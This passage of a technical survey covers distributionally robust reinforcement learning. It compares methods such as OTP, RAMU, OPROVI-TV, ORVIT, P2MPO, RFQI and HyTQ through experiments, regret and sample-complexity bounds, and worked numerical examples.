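Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU in 2023 on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety constraints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the safety budget allows 100 unsafe steps. Queeney and colleagues reused this design to test OTP in the 2024 journal version of their paper.

| Body | Tasks | A step is unsafe if | Changed parameter | Training value | Test range |
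|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Swing up | The cart leaves a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Walker | Walk, run | A joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped | Walk, run | A joint angle is too large | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

They trained five policies per task for a million steps each and ran each policy for ten episodes in every test environment. All methods used the same safe learning algorithm. One baseline had no robustness method. Another faced an adversary that took over the action in 5% or 10% of training steps. A third used domain randomization, training on parameter values drawn at random from either the middle half of the test range or a range for a different parameter, such as friction.

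The second column of the next table gives the share of policies and test environments in which the policy stayed within the safety budget. Return and safety cost are relative to the baseline without robustness.

| Method | Within budget | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
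| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

At deployment, OTP's policies were about as safe as those trained against the stronger adversary and had higher returns. OTP also had the lowest total safety cost during training, whereas the adversary caused extra unsafe steps. OTP was significantly safer than RAMU, and the small difference in return was not significant. Domain randomization had the highest return when it varied the right parameter but barely improved safety when it varied the wrong one. When Queeney and colleagues repeated the OTP comparison with a different safe learning algorithm, the share within budget rose from 62% to 92%.

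The results in the first of RAMU's two rows use the Wang transform, a risk measure that, unlike CVaR, keeps some weight on every outcome. With five draws and the published setting, the weights from worst to best outcome are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. The plain average already raised the share within budget from 51% to 74%, so much of RAMU's benefit came from varying the next states, and risk aversion added the rest.

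OTP's 2% shifts gave more safety than RAMU's 10% shifts, probably because OTP coordinates its shifts across the whole state. Suppose 24 coordinates each move by one unit and add equally to the value. OTP shrinks each move by 2%, for a total loss of 0.48. RAMU's random shifts partly cancel, so its five weighted draws lose only about 0.30 on average. With five coordinates, RAMU loses more than OTP, 0.14 compared with 0.10.

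The formal guarantees do not explain these results. Shortening the pole to three quarters of its length increases the change in its angular velocity per step by about 33%, well beyond both OTP's 4% cap and RAMU's 20% range. As with EWoK, training on one kind of disturbance seems to have helped with another. The evidence also covers only five simulated tasks, with one changed parameter per body and no physical robot.

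### Choosing the perturbations

These methods need less access during data collection, but their users still have to decide which perturbations are plausible. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of transport methods, where they explain that the cost function determines which changes count as small and the radius determines how cautious the policy becomes. Both original papers list such choices among their limitations.

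The percentage form requires no physical knowledge, but it excludes whole classes of disturbance. If a coordinate does not change during a recorded step, any percentage of that change is zero, so the coordinate stays where it is. A robot walking straight ahead in the simulator therefore gets no virtual sideways gust, however large rho is. With caps of 4% and 20%, neither method can reverse a movement either. A cost function based on physical distance would allow both sideways gusts and reversals, but the user would have to decide how to compare metres with radians per second.

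Choosing the size of the shifts can also require the access to perturbed environments that the method was meant to avoid. Queeney and Benosman compared average shifts of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on two tasks, across the perturbed test environments, and chose 10% because it gave good safety without much loss of return. An engineer with only the nominal environment can measure how much a larger shift reduces return there, but not how much it protects against perturbations.

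The distribution over kernels could instead come from data. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure to a posterior distribution, which describes what the data so far imply about an unknown kernel. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a known parametric family. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two risk measures, one for the randomness within a kernel and one for the uncertainty about kernels. A posterior removes some guesswork when the data come from the environment that matters, but if they come only from a simulator, it narrows around the simulator's kernel.

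### Impossible states and wrong values

Virtual next states may be impossible in any environment, because both methods can shift the coordinates of a state independently. For example, if a program records an angle by its sine and cosine, the shifted pair may no longer describe any angle, because the squares may not add up to one. Position and velocity can also become inconsistent. The mismatch is small at a radius of 2% but grows with the radius. EWoK avoids the problem by resampling among real next states.

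A more serious difficulty is that the value networks' estimates for virtual states may be wrong. The environment never continues from these states, so the learner has to extrapolate from nearby recorded states. As with a wrong entry in a value table, the error can make the policy too cautious or leave it unprotected, because OTP's adversary shifts transitions towards harmless states whose values are underestimated and away from dangerous states whose values are overestimated. RAMU picks its shifts at random, so it does not target these errors, but its sorting still gives the most weight to the virtual state with the lowest estimated value.

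*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026), a successor to OTP, shows how damaging this kind of extrapolation can be. Its method starts with a trained policy and a learned model of the environment. At each step of deployment, it plans ahead with the model, shifting every predicted next state, within a fixed radius, towards lower estimated value, and chooses actions that do well under these pessimistic predictions. It needs no further training, unlike the earlier method in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024), which built an adversary into the training of the same base algorithm, MBPO.

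The program uses several learned models and stops a planned sequence when their predictions of what comes next differ too much. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the planner did worse than the original policy without this cut-off. With it, the planner lost less performance than the original policy when the researchers changed the arm's damping or gear ratio. The planner had a similar benefit on Hopper, a one-legged robot, when they changed its torso mass or friction. Larger pessimistic shifts helped on Hopper up to a setting of about 0.075, but performance had dropped by the time the setting reached 0.12. On Reacher, planning without these shifts already produced a good part of the gain.

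The planner also evaluates shifted states with the ordinary value function, because training never produced a robust one. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that planning several steps ahead this way has no formal guarantee. They argue that it makes sense where the ordinary and robust value functions both assign low values to disastrous states, such as when the hopper is about to fall. The method also requires computation at deployment. On Hopper, with 20-step plans, it takes 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per step, depending on the graphics processor.

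The cut-off keeps the planner from relying on predictions far from its data, but it provides no information about what would happen there. OTP and RAMU have no comparable check, and they depend even more on which states the training policy visits, because each virtual state gets its value from the real states around it.

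## Exploring a single training environment

A learner with interactive access chooses the policy for each episode, so it can look for states that earlier policies missed. But every episode runs under the nominal kernel, and the finished policy has to do well under the worst-case kernel.

Theorists usually measure progress in this setting by regret. In each of K episodes the learner runs some policy, and the regret for that episode is the gap between the best possible robust value and the robust value of that policy. If total regret grows like √K, the average gap shrinks to zero, and a policy picked at random from those the learner has run will eventually be close to the best. If total regret grows in proportion to K, the learner is not improving. Regret does not count the rewards collected in training, so a learner can earn the maximum reward in every episode and still build up regret.

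### A state that training never shows

Lu and colleagues prove that regret proportional to K is sometimes unavoidable. Their example has a good state, a bad state, two actions and episodes of three steps. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Every episode starts in the good state and, under the nominal kernel, stays there. From the bad state at step 2, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball whose radius rho is at most q.

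With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and rho = 0.2, we can work out the robust values from the last step backwards:

1. At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
2. At step 2, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one. The good state is then worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with the better action and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 with the worse one.
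3. At step 1, the adversary moves 0.2 to the bad state again. The start is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58 if the policy takes the better action in the bad state, and 2.46 if it takes the worse one.

The difference is 0.12, or rho(p − q) in general. Training provides no information about which action is better, because every episode in both versions stays in the good state and earns 3. Whatever the learner does in the bad state, its probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two versions add up to 1, so in at least one version it chooses wrongly at least half the time. The expected regret in that version is at least rho(p − q)K/2, which is 60 after a thousand episodes and 60,000 after a million.

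Lu and colleagues make the regret bound depend on the horizon by joining H copies of the problem into one long episode. The bad state behaves exactly like the good one at the start of each copy, so every copy starts fresh and adds its own loss. The regret is then at least of order rho × H × K.

A generative model removes the difficulty. Ten draws of each action in the bad state would identify the better one more than 99% of the time. A local simulator would not help, because no episode reaches the bad state.

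Lu and colleagues point out that the result still holds if, under the nominal kernel, the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H) rather than zero. For H = 30 that is about one step in a billion, so the learner waits tens of millions of episodes for a single visit. Dong and coauthors (2022) had claimed regret of order √K for total variation whenever the nominal kernel can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues report that the proof misapplies a lemma.

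This problem is called support shift, and it can be common even when the radius is small. If an adversary diverts 0.1 of the probability at each of 10 steps, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of episodes reach a state that may never appear in training. At rho = 0.01, the share is 10% over 10 steps but 63% over 100. How much this matters depends on what the policy could still gain or lose in those states. In the three-step example with rho = 0.001, the loss from guessing is only 0.0003 per episode, so a learner that tolerates larger errors can ignore the bad state.

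### When the worst state is worth nothing

The lower bound depends on the bad state having a nonzero value. At step 2 its value is 0.7 or 0.1, depending on the choice the learner cannot investigate. If its value were 0 under every policy, the choice would not matter.

Lu and colleagues turn this observation into an assumption, which they call vanishing minimal value: in at least one state, even the best policy has a robust value of 0. Since rewards are never negative, the lowest robust value is then 0 at every later step too, and for every policy. In the total variation formula from the first section, the term min V disappears, and the worst expectation becomes

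max over η of [ (1 − rho) η − E(η − V(s′))₊ ].

A learner can estimate everything in this formula from ordinary episodes, without knowing which state is worst or ever visiting it.

Rarely visited states also stop being a problem. Lu and colleagues prove that, when the minimum value is 0, the total variation update equals 1 − rho times the worst expectation over a different set of kernels, those that make no next state more than 1/(1 − rho) times as likely as the nominal kernel does. In the running example, the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. With rho = 0.2, the ratio is capped at 1.25, so the bad state's probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.125. The worst expectation is then 8.75, and the update gives 0.8 × 8.75 = 7, as before.

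The two factors cancel along a whole path. Each step can make the path at most 1/(1 − rho) times as likely, but it also multiplies the path's later rewards by 1 − rho. A state that a policy visits in one training episode in a million therefore has a weight of at most one in a million in that policy's robust value. The learner doesn't need to know much about such a state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

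Earlier work used a stronger condition, the existence of fail-states, which are states that earn nothing and that the process never leaves under the nominal kernel. Panaganti and coauthors (2022) introduced the condition for learning from fixed datasets, and Liu and Xu (2024) used it for interactive learning with linear models. Every problem with fail-states has a vanishing minimal value, but some problems without fail-states do too. For example, a state that earns nothing and leads to a rewarding state with probability exactly rho is not a fail-state, because the process can leave it. Its robust value is still 0, because the adversary can remove that probability.

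The assumption is plausible when some failure leaves the agent unable to earn any more reward. It holds for a walking robot that earns rewards only while upright and cannot get up after a fall. It also holds for a task with a single reward at the goal, if the adversary can trap the agent along the way. It does not hold for a robot that can fall, get up and walk on, because its return depends on how well it recovers. It also fails for a machine that can break down in several ways, if the machine can still earn some reward from every state, including after a breakdown.

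A designer can also make the assumption true by definition. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues apply their method to a warehouse that orders one product under uncertain demand. When unfilled orders exceed a threshold B, their model stops tracking the stock and assigns zero reward for the rest of the episode. With a capacity of I items and orders of at most Q, the number of training episodes needed is of order

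min(H, 1/rho) H² (I + B) Q / ε².

For I = 50, B = 20, Q = 20, H = 10 and rho = 0.1, that comes to 1.4 million simulated episodes at an error of 1 out of a possible 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. The largest possible demand does not enter the formula. In exchange, the model is more pessimistic. It exaggerates the damage if a real warehouse could clear its backlog within a week. It also lets a full warehouse fall straight into failure even when no possible demand could empty it, because the uncertainty set is a ball around the stock transitions instead of the demand.

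We can use the same device on the hard example by adding a fail-state that the nominal kernel never reaches. The adversary prefers this state to the bad state, so the start is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 whatever the policy does in the bad state. The learner can solve this modified problem, and 2.44 is a valid lower bound for the original one, in which the two policies guarantee 2.58 and 2.46. But the learner still can't tell which policy is better. When rho = 0, adding the fail-state changes nothing, so the assumption does not restrict ordinary reinforcement learning.

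### Optimistic exploration with pessimistic planning

With this assumption, Lu and colleagues build an algorithm called OPROVI-TV. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the nominal kernel from all earlier episodes. If an action in some state led to a given next state in 30 of 100 visits, the estimate is 0.3. For a state and action that it has never tried, it gives every next state the same probability.
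2. It works backwards from the last step and computes an upper and a lower estimate of each robust value. Both use the robust update with the formula above. The upper estimate adds a bonus for uncertainty and the lower one subtracts it.
3. In each state it selects the action with the highest upper estimate.
4. It runs this policy for one episode in the nominal environment and adds the transitions to its data.

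After K episodes it returns one of the policies it has run, chosen at random.

The bonus drives exploration because it is large for state-action pairs with few visits, which raises their upper estimates and leads the policy to try them. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the policy moves on if an action turns out to be bad. The main part of the bonus is proportional to √(variance/n), where n is the number of visits and the variance is that of the estimated next value.

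The learner is optimistic about what the nominal kernel might be and pessimistic about how far deployment might depart from it. The two do not cancel out, because data reduce only the uncertainty about the nominal kernel, while the radius stays at rho however long the learner trains.

The upper estimates never exceed min(H, 1/rho). As in planning with a generative model, a larger radius narrows the gap between the best and worst states, and here the worst state has value 0. With H = 100 and rho = 0.2, no policy has a robust value above 5. This cap limits how much a large bonus can mislead the learner, so the learner again needs fewer samples when the radius is larger.

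Lu and colleagues prove that the regret is of order √(min(H, 1/rho) H² SAK), and that

min(H, 1/rho) H² SA / ε²

episodes are enough to come within ε of the best robust value, up to constants and logarithms. At rho = 0 this is the optimal rate for ordinary exploration. For S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 100 and rho = 0.2, the theorem covers errors up to about 0.05, and at that error it gives 2 × 10¹¹ episodes.

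The formula looks the same as the one for planning with a generative model, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), and Lu and colleagues say that the two match. But theirs counts episodes, while the other counts single transitions. An episode here has 100 transitions, so the learner uses 100 times as many transitions. It also has more to learn, because the kernel may differ at each of the 100 steps. Per unknown distribution, exploration needs no more transitions than sampling at will, apart from constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, but only under the assumption.

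OPROVI-TV needs more memory and computation than one would expect from the sample bound. With a separate kernel for each step, the count table has up to HS²A = 10⁹ entries, and the algorithm as written computes a new plan before every episode. Lu and colleagues report no experiments.

### Changing the distance instead

KL and chi-square balls contain only kernels whose transitions are all possible under the nominal kernel, so the hard example becomes trivial with either distance. Under every kernel in the set, the agent never leaves the good state, so the start is worth 3 under every policy and the choice in the bad state no longer matters. Work that uses these distances therefore does not contradict the lower bound, which is about total variation. It replaces the assumption about rewards with the assumption that every transition possible in deployment is also possible in training.

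*ORVIT*, published in 2026, presents an algorithm of this type. It follows the same loop as OPROVI-TV, with the robust update and the bonus adapted to the distance. For chi-square, its authors claim that

H⁵ (1 + rho) SA / ε²

transitions are enough, without fail-states or any other structural assumption, and they give a lower bound of the same order. In the example with H = 100 and rho = 0.2, this is about 2,400 times what OPROVI-TV needs under total variation.

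For KL they obtain

H⁵ exp(2H²) SA / (p_min rho² ε²),

where p_min is a lower bound on every positive transition probability. The paper lists this result under "no additional assumption", although the theorem requires that such a bound exists. The exponential factor is about 10⁸⁷ for H = 10, so the formula establishes that the regret grows like √K but is no guide to how many episodes a user would need. It also goes to infinity as rho shrinks to zero, where the problem turns into the ordinary one. The KL lower bound appears with p_min in the denominator in one place and 1 − p_min in another, which makes it hard to tell how far apart the two bounds are.

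Rare events keep the KL bonus large. The bonus is proportional to 1/√(n × p̂), where n is the number of visits to a state and action and p̂ is the estimated probability of the rarest next state seen there. The product n × p̂ is the number of times that rarest next state has occurred. If it has occurred once in 10,000 visits, the bonus is as large as after a single visit.

In an earlier version of the same work, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) go further and say that KL and chi-square sets "are not affected by rarely visited states". This seems wrong, because a chi-square adversary can make an unlikely transition much more likely, and these increases multiply over many steps.

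The following problem has three states, called chain, good and bad, and episodes of 62 steps. For the first 60 steps, either action in the chain state keeps the process there with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it to the good state for the rest of the episode. At step 61, if the process is still in the chain state, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The only reward is 1 for being in the good state at the last step. As in the example by Lu and colleagues, the problem has two versions, which differ only in which action leads to the good state at step 61.

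Raising a probability from 0.5 to 1 has a chi-square divergence of 1, so with rho = 1 the adversary can keep the process in the chain state until step 61 with certainty. A policy's robust value is therefore 1 if it would choose correctly there and 0 if it would not. In training, the process gets that far with probability 2^(−60), or about once in 10¹⁸ episodes. Until it does, the learner can only guess, and in at least one version its error is 0.5 or more. Yet according to the chi-square bound, about 3 × 10⁹ episodes are enough for an error of 0.25, ignoring constants and logarithms.

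Either the hidden constants grow exponentially with H or the theorem needs a condition missing from the paper. A smaller radius slows the effect but does not remove it. At rho = 0.2, the same construction works if the process stays on the chain with probability 5/6 at each step. Training then reaches the end of a 100-step chain about once in 83 million episodes.

According to *ORVIT*, He and coauthors (2025) make such a condition explicit by assuming a limit on the supremal visitation ratio, which compares how often the agent visits a state under the worst kernel and under the nominal kernel. Their regret bounds grow with this ratio, and so does the lower bound of order √(ratio × K) that *ORVIT* lists for their setting. In the chain problem the ratio is 2⁶⁰. *ORVIT* fairly criticises the condition because users cannot check it in advance, but the chain problem suggests that something like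 it is necessary.

Another result by Lu and colleagues, for sets that only cap the ratio between deployment and training probabilities at 1/(1 − rho), supports this. Under such a cap, no new transitions can appear. Their proof that a learner can explore efficiently requires a discount factor of at most 1 − rho. With a cap of 2, rewards must lose at least half their weight at every step, so the reward at the end of the chain counts for almost nothing and the wrong choice does little harm. Under total variation, the worthless state has the same effect as that discount, but an undiscounted chi-square problem has neither a worthless state nor a discount.

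*ORVIT* compares its method experimentally with ordinary optimistic exploration and with ORBIT, the algorithm of He and coauthors. The experiments used a gambling game with 20 states and a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice, with horizons of 40 and 80 steps and radii of 0.05 for chi-square and 0.1 for KL. Over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs, the paper's method had the lowest robust regret, and its lead over ordinary optimistic exploration grew with the horizon. These results support the algorithm on small problems. They probably do not test the difficulty in the chain problem, since neither environment requires a long series of unlikely steps to reach an important choice.

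### Too many states to count

Every method so far in this section keeps a count for each state and action. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the counts with a class of candidate value functions, which could be neural networks. Their learner also uses the data to fit a second function, which gives a value of η in the total variation formula for each state and action. It uses this function to estimate how badly each candidate violates the robust Bellman equation. It then explores optimistically among the candidates that fit the data well, instead of adding a bonus to each state and action.

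The number of episodes needed depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. A candidate may nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the states that earlier policies visited but violate it badly on those that a new policy visits. Running the new policy then reveals an error that the old data could not. The dimension is roughly the length of the longest possible series of such errors. For a table, it is at most about the number of state-action pairs, up to logarithms. For a highly structured class, it can be much smaller, even with infinitely many states. The regret grows more slowly than K and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

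The paper assumes that any next state with zero probability under the nominal kernel also has zero probability under every kernel in the uncertainty set. It describes this restriction as "without loss of generality", but it excludes exactly the case in the lower bound. Total variation sets satisfy the restriction only under a further assumption.

Ghosh and colleagues say their regret bounds depend only on the robust dimension. If so, the chain problem raises the same doubt as before. The dimension counts errors on states that policies visit in the nominal environment, so it barely reflects a wrong value at the end of the chain, even though the value there determines the robust value.

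### Learning against an opponent

Lu and colleagues also extend OPROVI-TV to a robust Markov game, in which one player tries to maximise the total reward and an opponent tries to minimise it, under the kernel that is worst for the first player. The learner controls only the first player. Its benchmark is the robust Nash value, the highest return it can guarantee against every opponent and every kernel in the set.

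The algorithm keeps the opponent and the adversary separate because merging them into a single enemy would change the game. The opponent has to act without seeing the learner's current action, whereas the adversary's worst kernel may differ for each pair of actions. At every state and step, the algorithm applies the robust update to each pair of actions and then solves a small matrix game between the learner and the opponent.

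The learner must see the opponent's actions, and the lowest robust value must be 0 for every pair of policies, which an absorbing state with no reward ensures. With B actions for the opponent, the regret is of order min(H, 1/rho) × HS√(ABK). In the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions per player, H = 100 and rho = 0.2, reaching a given average regret takes about 50,000 times as many episodes as with a single learner. Part of the increase comes from the extra action pairs and the rest from a cruder bonus. Lu and colleagues need this bonus because the real opponent may not play the way the planner expects, so the lower estimates no longer apply.

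With more players, the number of joint actions becomes the main obstacle. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) avoid explicit dependence on this number by learning value functions from a class, as in the single-player case. The method's regret depends on a coefficient that measures how well small errors on training data guarantee accurate values when the players' strategies interact. In tests with total variation sets, the method's performance fell much less than that of its non-robust counterpart when the transitions changed, and it stayed competitive with an exact robust method that uses tables.

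The uncertainty sets in these games again contain only next states that the nominal kernel allows. Ghosh and colleagues also report that an earlier decentralised method requires a radius of at most the larger of ε/(SH²) and p_min/H. With 1,000 states, 100 steps, p_min = 0.001 and an error of 1, the limit is 0.00001, so deployment can barely differ from training.

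## Learning from fixed datasets, alone or with new interaction

A learner with only a fixed dataset cannot run new episodes to look for states missing from its data, as an interactive learner can. Its guarantee therefore depends on what someone else recorded, usually in the nominal environment.

### What the log has to cover

Full coverage means that the log contains enough data about everything a learner might do. Some papers require every state-action pair to appear with at least a fixed probability, while others require the log to cover every pair that some policy would visit. Partial coverage requires only the pairs that the best policy visits. In ordinary offline learning, this is enough for a cautious learner, because it can avoid whatever the log does not cover.

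Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt partial coverage to robust problems. Their robust partial coverage coefficient is

C = max over steps h and kernels P in U of Σ d\*(s, a)² / d_log(s, a).

Here d\*(s, a) is the probability that the best robust policy is in state s and takes action a at step h under kernel P. d_log(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that produced the log, under the nominal kernel. If any pair has d_log = 0 and d\* > 0, C is infinite.

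Suppose a robot starts upright and slips on its first step with probability 0.01. It can then kneel, which gets it upright again with probability 0.9, or lunge, which works with probability 0.3. An operator who already follows the best policy records 1,000 episodes, and about ten of them include a slip followed by a kneel at step 2. This log is ideal for the nominal kernel because it was recorded with the policy to be learned, and the sum equals 1. A total variation radius of 0.2 lets the adversary raise the probability of a slip to 0.21. The sum at step 2 is then 0.79²/0.99 + 0.21²/0.01, or about 5.0, of which the slipped state contributes about 4.4.

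If the nominal robot never slips, the log contains no recoveries at all and C is infinite. A million more episodes from the same operator would not show whether to kneel or lunge, although a fifth of the deployment runs may depend on it. This is support shift again, but a log offers a way out that live episodes do not. Lu and colleagues point out that some problems that are intractable through interaction become tractable with a dataset that covers deployment well. An engineer could lay the robot down by hand and record what follows. (Strictly, the definition above excludes such records, because Blanchet and colleagues assume that the whole log consists of ordinary nominal episodes.)

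Under total variation, partial coverage lets the log omit bad actions but not states. The standard formula lets the adversary put probability up to rho on any state, so C is finite only if the log contains every state from the second step on, each with the action that the best policy would take there. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier proofs of this kind actually rely on the narrower formula, which allows only next states that the nominal kernel can produce. That removes the infinite coefficients, but C can still be very large. In the sixty-step chain from the previous section, a KL radius of 0.7 is enough to keep the process on the chain with certainty, and C is then at least 2⁶⁰.

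### Double pessimism

The method that Blanchet and colleagues build on this definition is called P2MPO. It works as follows:

1. It estimates the nominal kernel by maximum likelihood. In a table this is the share of recorded visits that led to each next state.
2. It forms a confidence region, which contains every kernel close enough to the estimate on the recorded state-action pairs.
3. It scores each policy by its lowest return over two choices in a row: first any kernel P in the confidence region, then any kernel within rho of P.
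4. It returns the policy with the highest score.

The first choice guards against errors in the estimate and the second against a change of environment.

Suppose that in the log, kneeling worked 88 times out of 100 and lunging worked twice out of two. A learner that guards only against a change of environment subtracts 0.2 from each success rate, gets 0.68 for kneeling and 0.8 for lunging, and lunges. P2MPO limits the average squared error over all records, so the error it allows for one pair is inversely proportional to the square root of that pair's count. If it allows 0.1 after 100 records, it allows 0.71 after two. Subtracting both this error and the 0.2 gives 0.88 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.58 for kneeling and 1 − 0.71 − 0.2 = 0.09 for lunging, so the robot kneels.

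The first layer also helps with outcomes missing from the sample. A KL adversary cannot give probability to an outcome that has none in the kernel it starts from, but the confidence region contains kernels in which the missing outcome is rare rather than impossible, and the adversary can start from one of those.

For total variation, a single ball can cover both layers. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the nominal kernel, a ball of radius 0.3 around the estimate contains everything within 0.2 of the nominal kernel. With the same estimation error, a user who sets rho = 0.2 has only 0.1 left to cover a difference between training and deployment. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) uses the radius to cover sampling error alone. It draws an uncertainty set around the estimated kernel and proves that the set contains the true kernel with high probability, which turns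 a robust method into a pessimistic method for ordinary offline learning.

Partial coverage suffices because, as long as the confidence region contains the nominal kernel, P2MPO never scores a policy above its true robust value. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy, so its true robust value is at least the best policy's score. The loss is therefore no larger than the amount by which P2MPO underrates the best policy. Only data about the best policy affect that amount, so the bound holds however badly P2MPO underrates the other policies.

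For a table with a total variation set, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the loss is of order

H² √(C S² A / n)

after n episodes, up to logarithms. With S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 100 and C = 5, an error of 1 takes 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes. For KL the bound has an extra factor of exp(H/λ)/rho, where λ comes from a further regularity assumption.

For tabular problems, *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) had already combined pessimism with a similar coverage condition. According to Blanchet and colleagues, its method subtracts a separate penalty for each state-action pair. Under KL, the method avoids the exponential factor, but its bound grows with 1/d_min and 1/p_min. Here d_min is the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair in the log, and p_min is the smallest positive probability of any transition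 under the best robust policy. These quantities are of little use when states are continuous, because both can be arbitrarily close to zero.

P2MPO gives up the tabular penalty to handle larger problems. One of these is the factored process, in which a state consists of several coordinates and each coordinate depends on only a few others. Ten coordinates of ten values each give 10¹⁰ states, but if each coordinate depends on two others, the bound involves a sum of only 10 × 10³ terms. The adversary must have the same structure and disturb each coordinate separately.

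The confidence region limits an average over all pairs, so it is not rectangular, and step 3 cannot use the robust Bellman equation directly. P2MPO is best read as a proof of what can be learned from a log, and it assumes an idealised optimiser does the computation.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, start from something that a computer can run. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration repeatedly trains a function Q to predict r + γV(s′) on the recorded transitions. Their robust version, RFQI, trains two functions. The second, g(s, a), supplies the number η from the total variation formula for every state and action at once. Each round has two steps:

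1. With Q fixed, choose g to minimise the average of (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − rho) g(s, a) over the log.
2. With g fixed, fit the next Q by least squares to r + γ [(1 − rho) g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊].

Because g comes from the whole log, each record needs only one next state, as in the methods that learn a threshold from earlier visits.

RFQI assumes a fail-state, so that min V is zero. It also assumes that the log covers every policy, but only under the nominal kernel: no policy may visit a pair more than √C times as often as the log does. (C is thus the square of the usual ratio.)

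Nominal coverage is enough for a robust guarantee because the adversary's worst choice is to move probability to the fail-state, whose value the learner already knows. No other state becomes more likely than under the nominal kernel, so a log that covers nominal visits also covers visits to those states under the worst kernel. This argument applies to the slipping robot only if a slip ends the run.

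RFQI needs data covering every policy because it does not lower its value estimates where data is scarce. If the fitted Q-function overestimates an action because its only two records happened to have good outcomes, the final policy takes that action.

Blanchet and colleagues call robust partial coverage much weaker than full coverage, including coverage of every policy. It is weaker because it concerns only one policy, but it is also stronger in that it must hold for every kernel in the set. If the nominal robot never slips and the log contains every action in every upright state, RFQI's coverage condition holds, but P2MPO's coefficient under the standard total variation formula is infinite.

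The bound for RFQI, apart from errors that arise when the two function classes are too limited, is of order

√(C log(|F||G|) / N) / (rho (1 − γ)³)

after N transitions, where F and G are the classes from which the learner picks Q and g. Like the first bounds for planning from samples, it goes to infinity as rho shrinks to zero, which is probably a flaw of the proof.

In 2022 experiments, researchers trained RFQI on logs from unmodified simulators and tested it on modified ones. On Cartpole with a different force or noisy actions, it did better than ordinary fitted Q-iteration and DQN, and about as well as a "soft-robust" DQN trained on live data from several kernels. On Hopper, as the researchers altered the leg joint's stiffness, RFQI's reward hardly changed at first, then fell more slowly than that of the non-robust methods.

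### Adding new interaction to a log

A learner with both a log and interactive access can learn from both. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) do this with the HyTQ algorithm in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*. In each round, HyTQ runs its current policy in the nominal environment and adds one new transition for each step of the episode to its data. It then refits two functions, much like those of RFQI, on the log and the new data together, working backwards from the last step.

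The analysis splits the loss in each round into two parts. The first comes from underrating states that the best robust policy visits. The log has to cover these states, because a policy avoids states it underrates and new interaction may therefore never correct the error. The second part comes from overrating states that the current policy visits. The log may not cover these, but the next episode will provide data on them.

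The log therefore has to cover only the best robust policy instead of every policy, and only under the nominal kernel. The formal condition is weaker still. It requires a bound on the transfer coefficient C(π\*), which is the ratio of the average violation of the robust Bellman equation along the best policy's path to the average violation on the log. The log may lack some states on that path if no function in the class can be badly wrong there while fitting well elsewhere.

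| Method | Visits the log must cover | Main further assumptions | Loss, up to constants and logarithms of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Every policy, nominal kernel | Fail-state, rich function classes | √(C log(\|F\|\|G\|) / N) / (rho (1 − γ)³) |
| P2MPO, total variation, table | Best robust policy, every kernel in the set | Rectangular set | H² √(C S² A / n) |
| HyTQ | Best robust policy, nominal kernel | Fail-state, rich function classes, bilinear structure of dimension d | C (λ + H) log(\|F\|\|G\|) √(d H³ / N) |

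N is the number of transitions and n is the number of episodes. C is defined differently in each row, and in the last row it is the larger of C(π\*) and 1. Bilinear structure means, roughly, that the errors a policy can encounter vary in only d independent ways, so experience with some policies limits how wrong the learner can be about the others.

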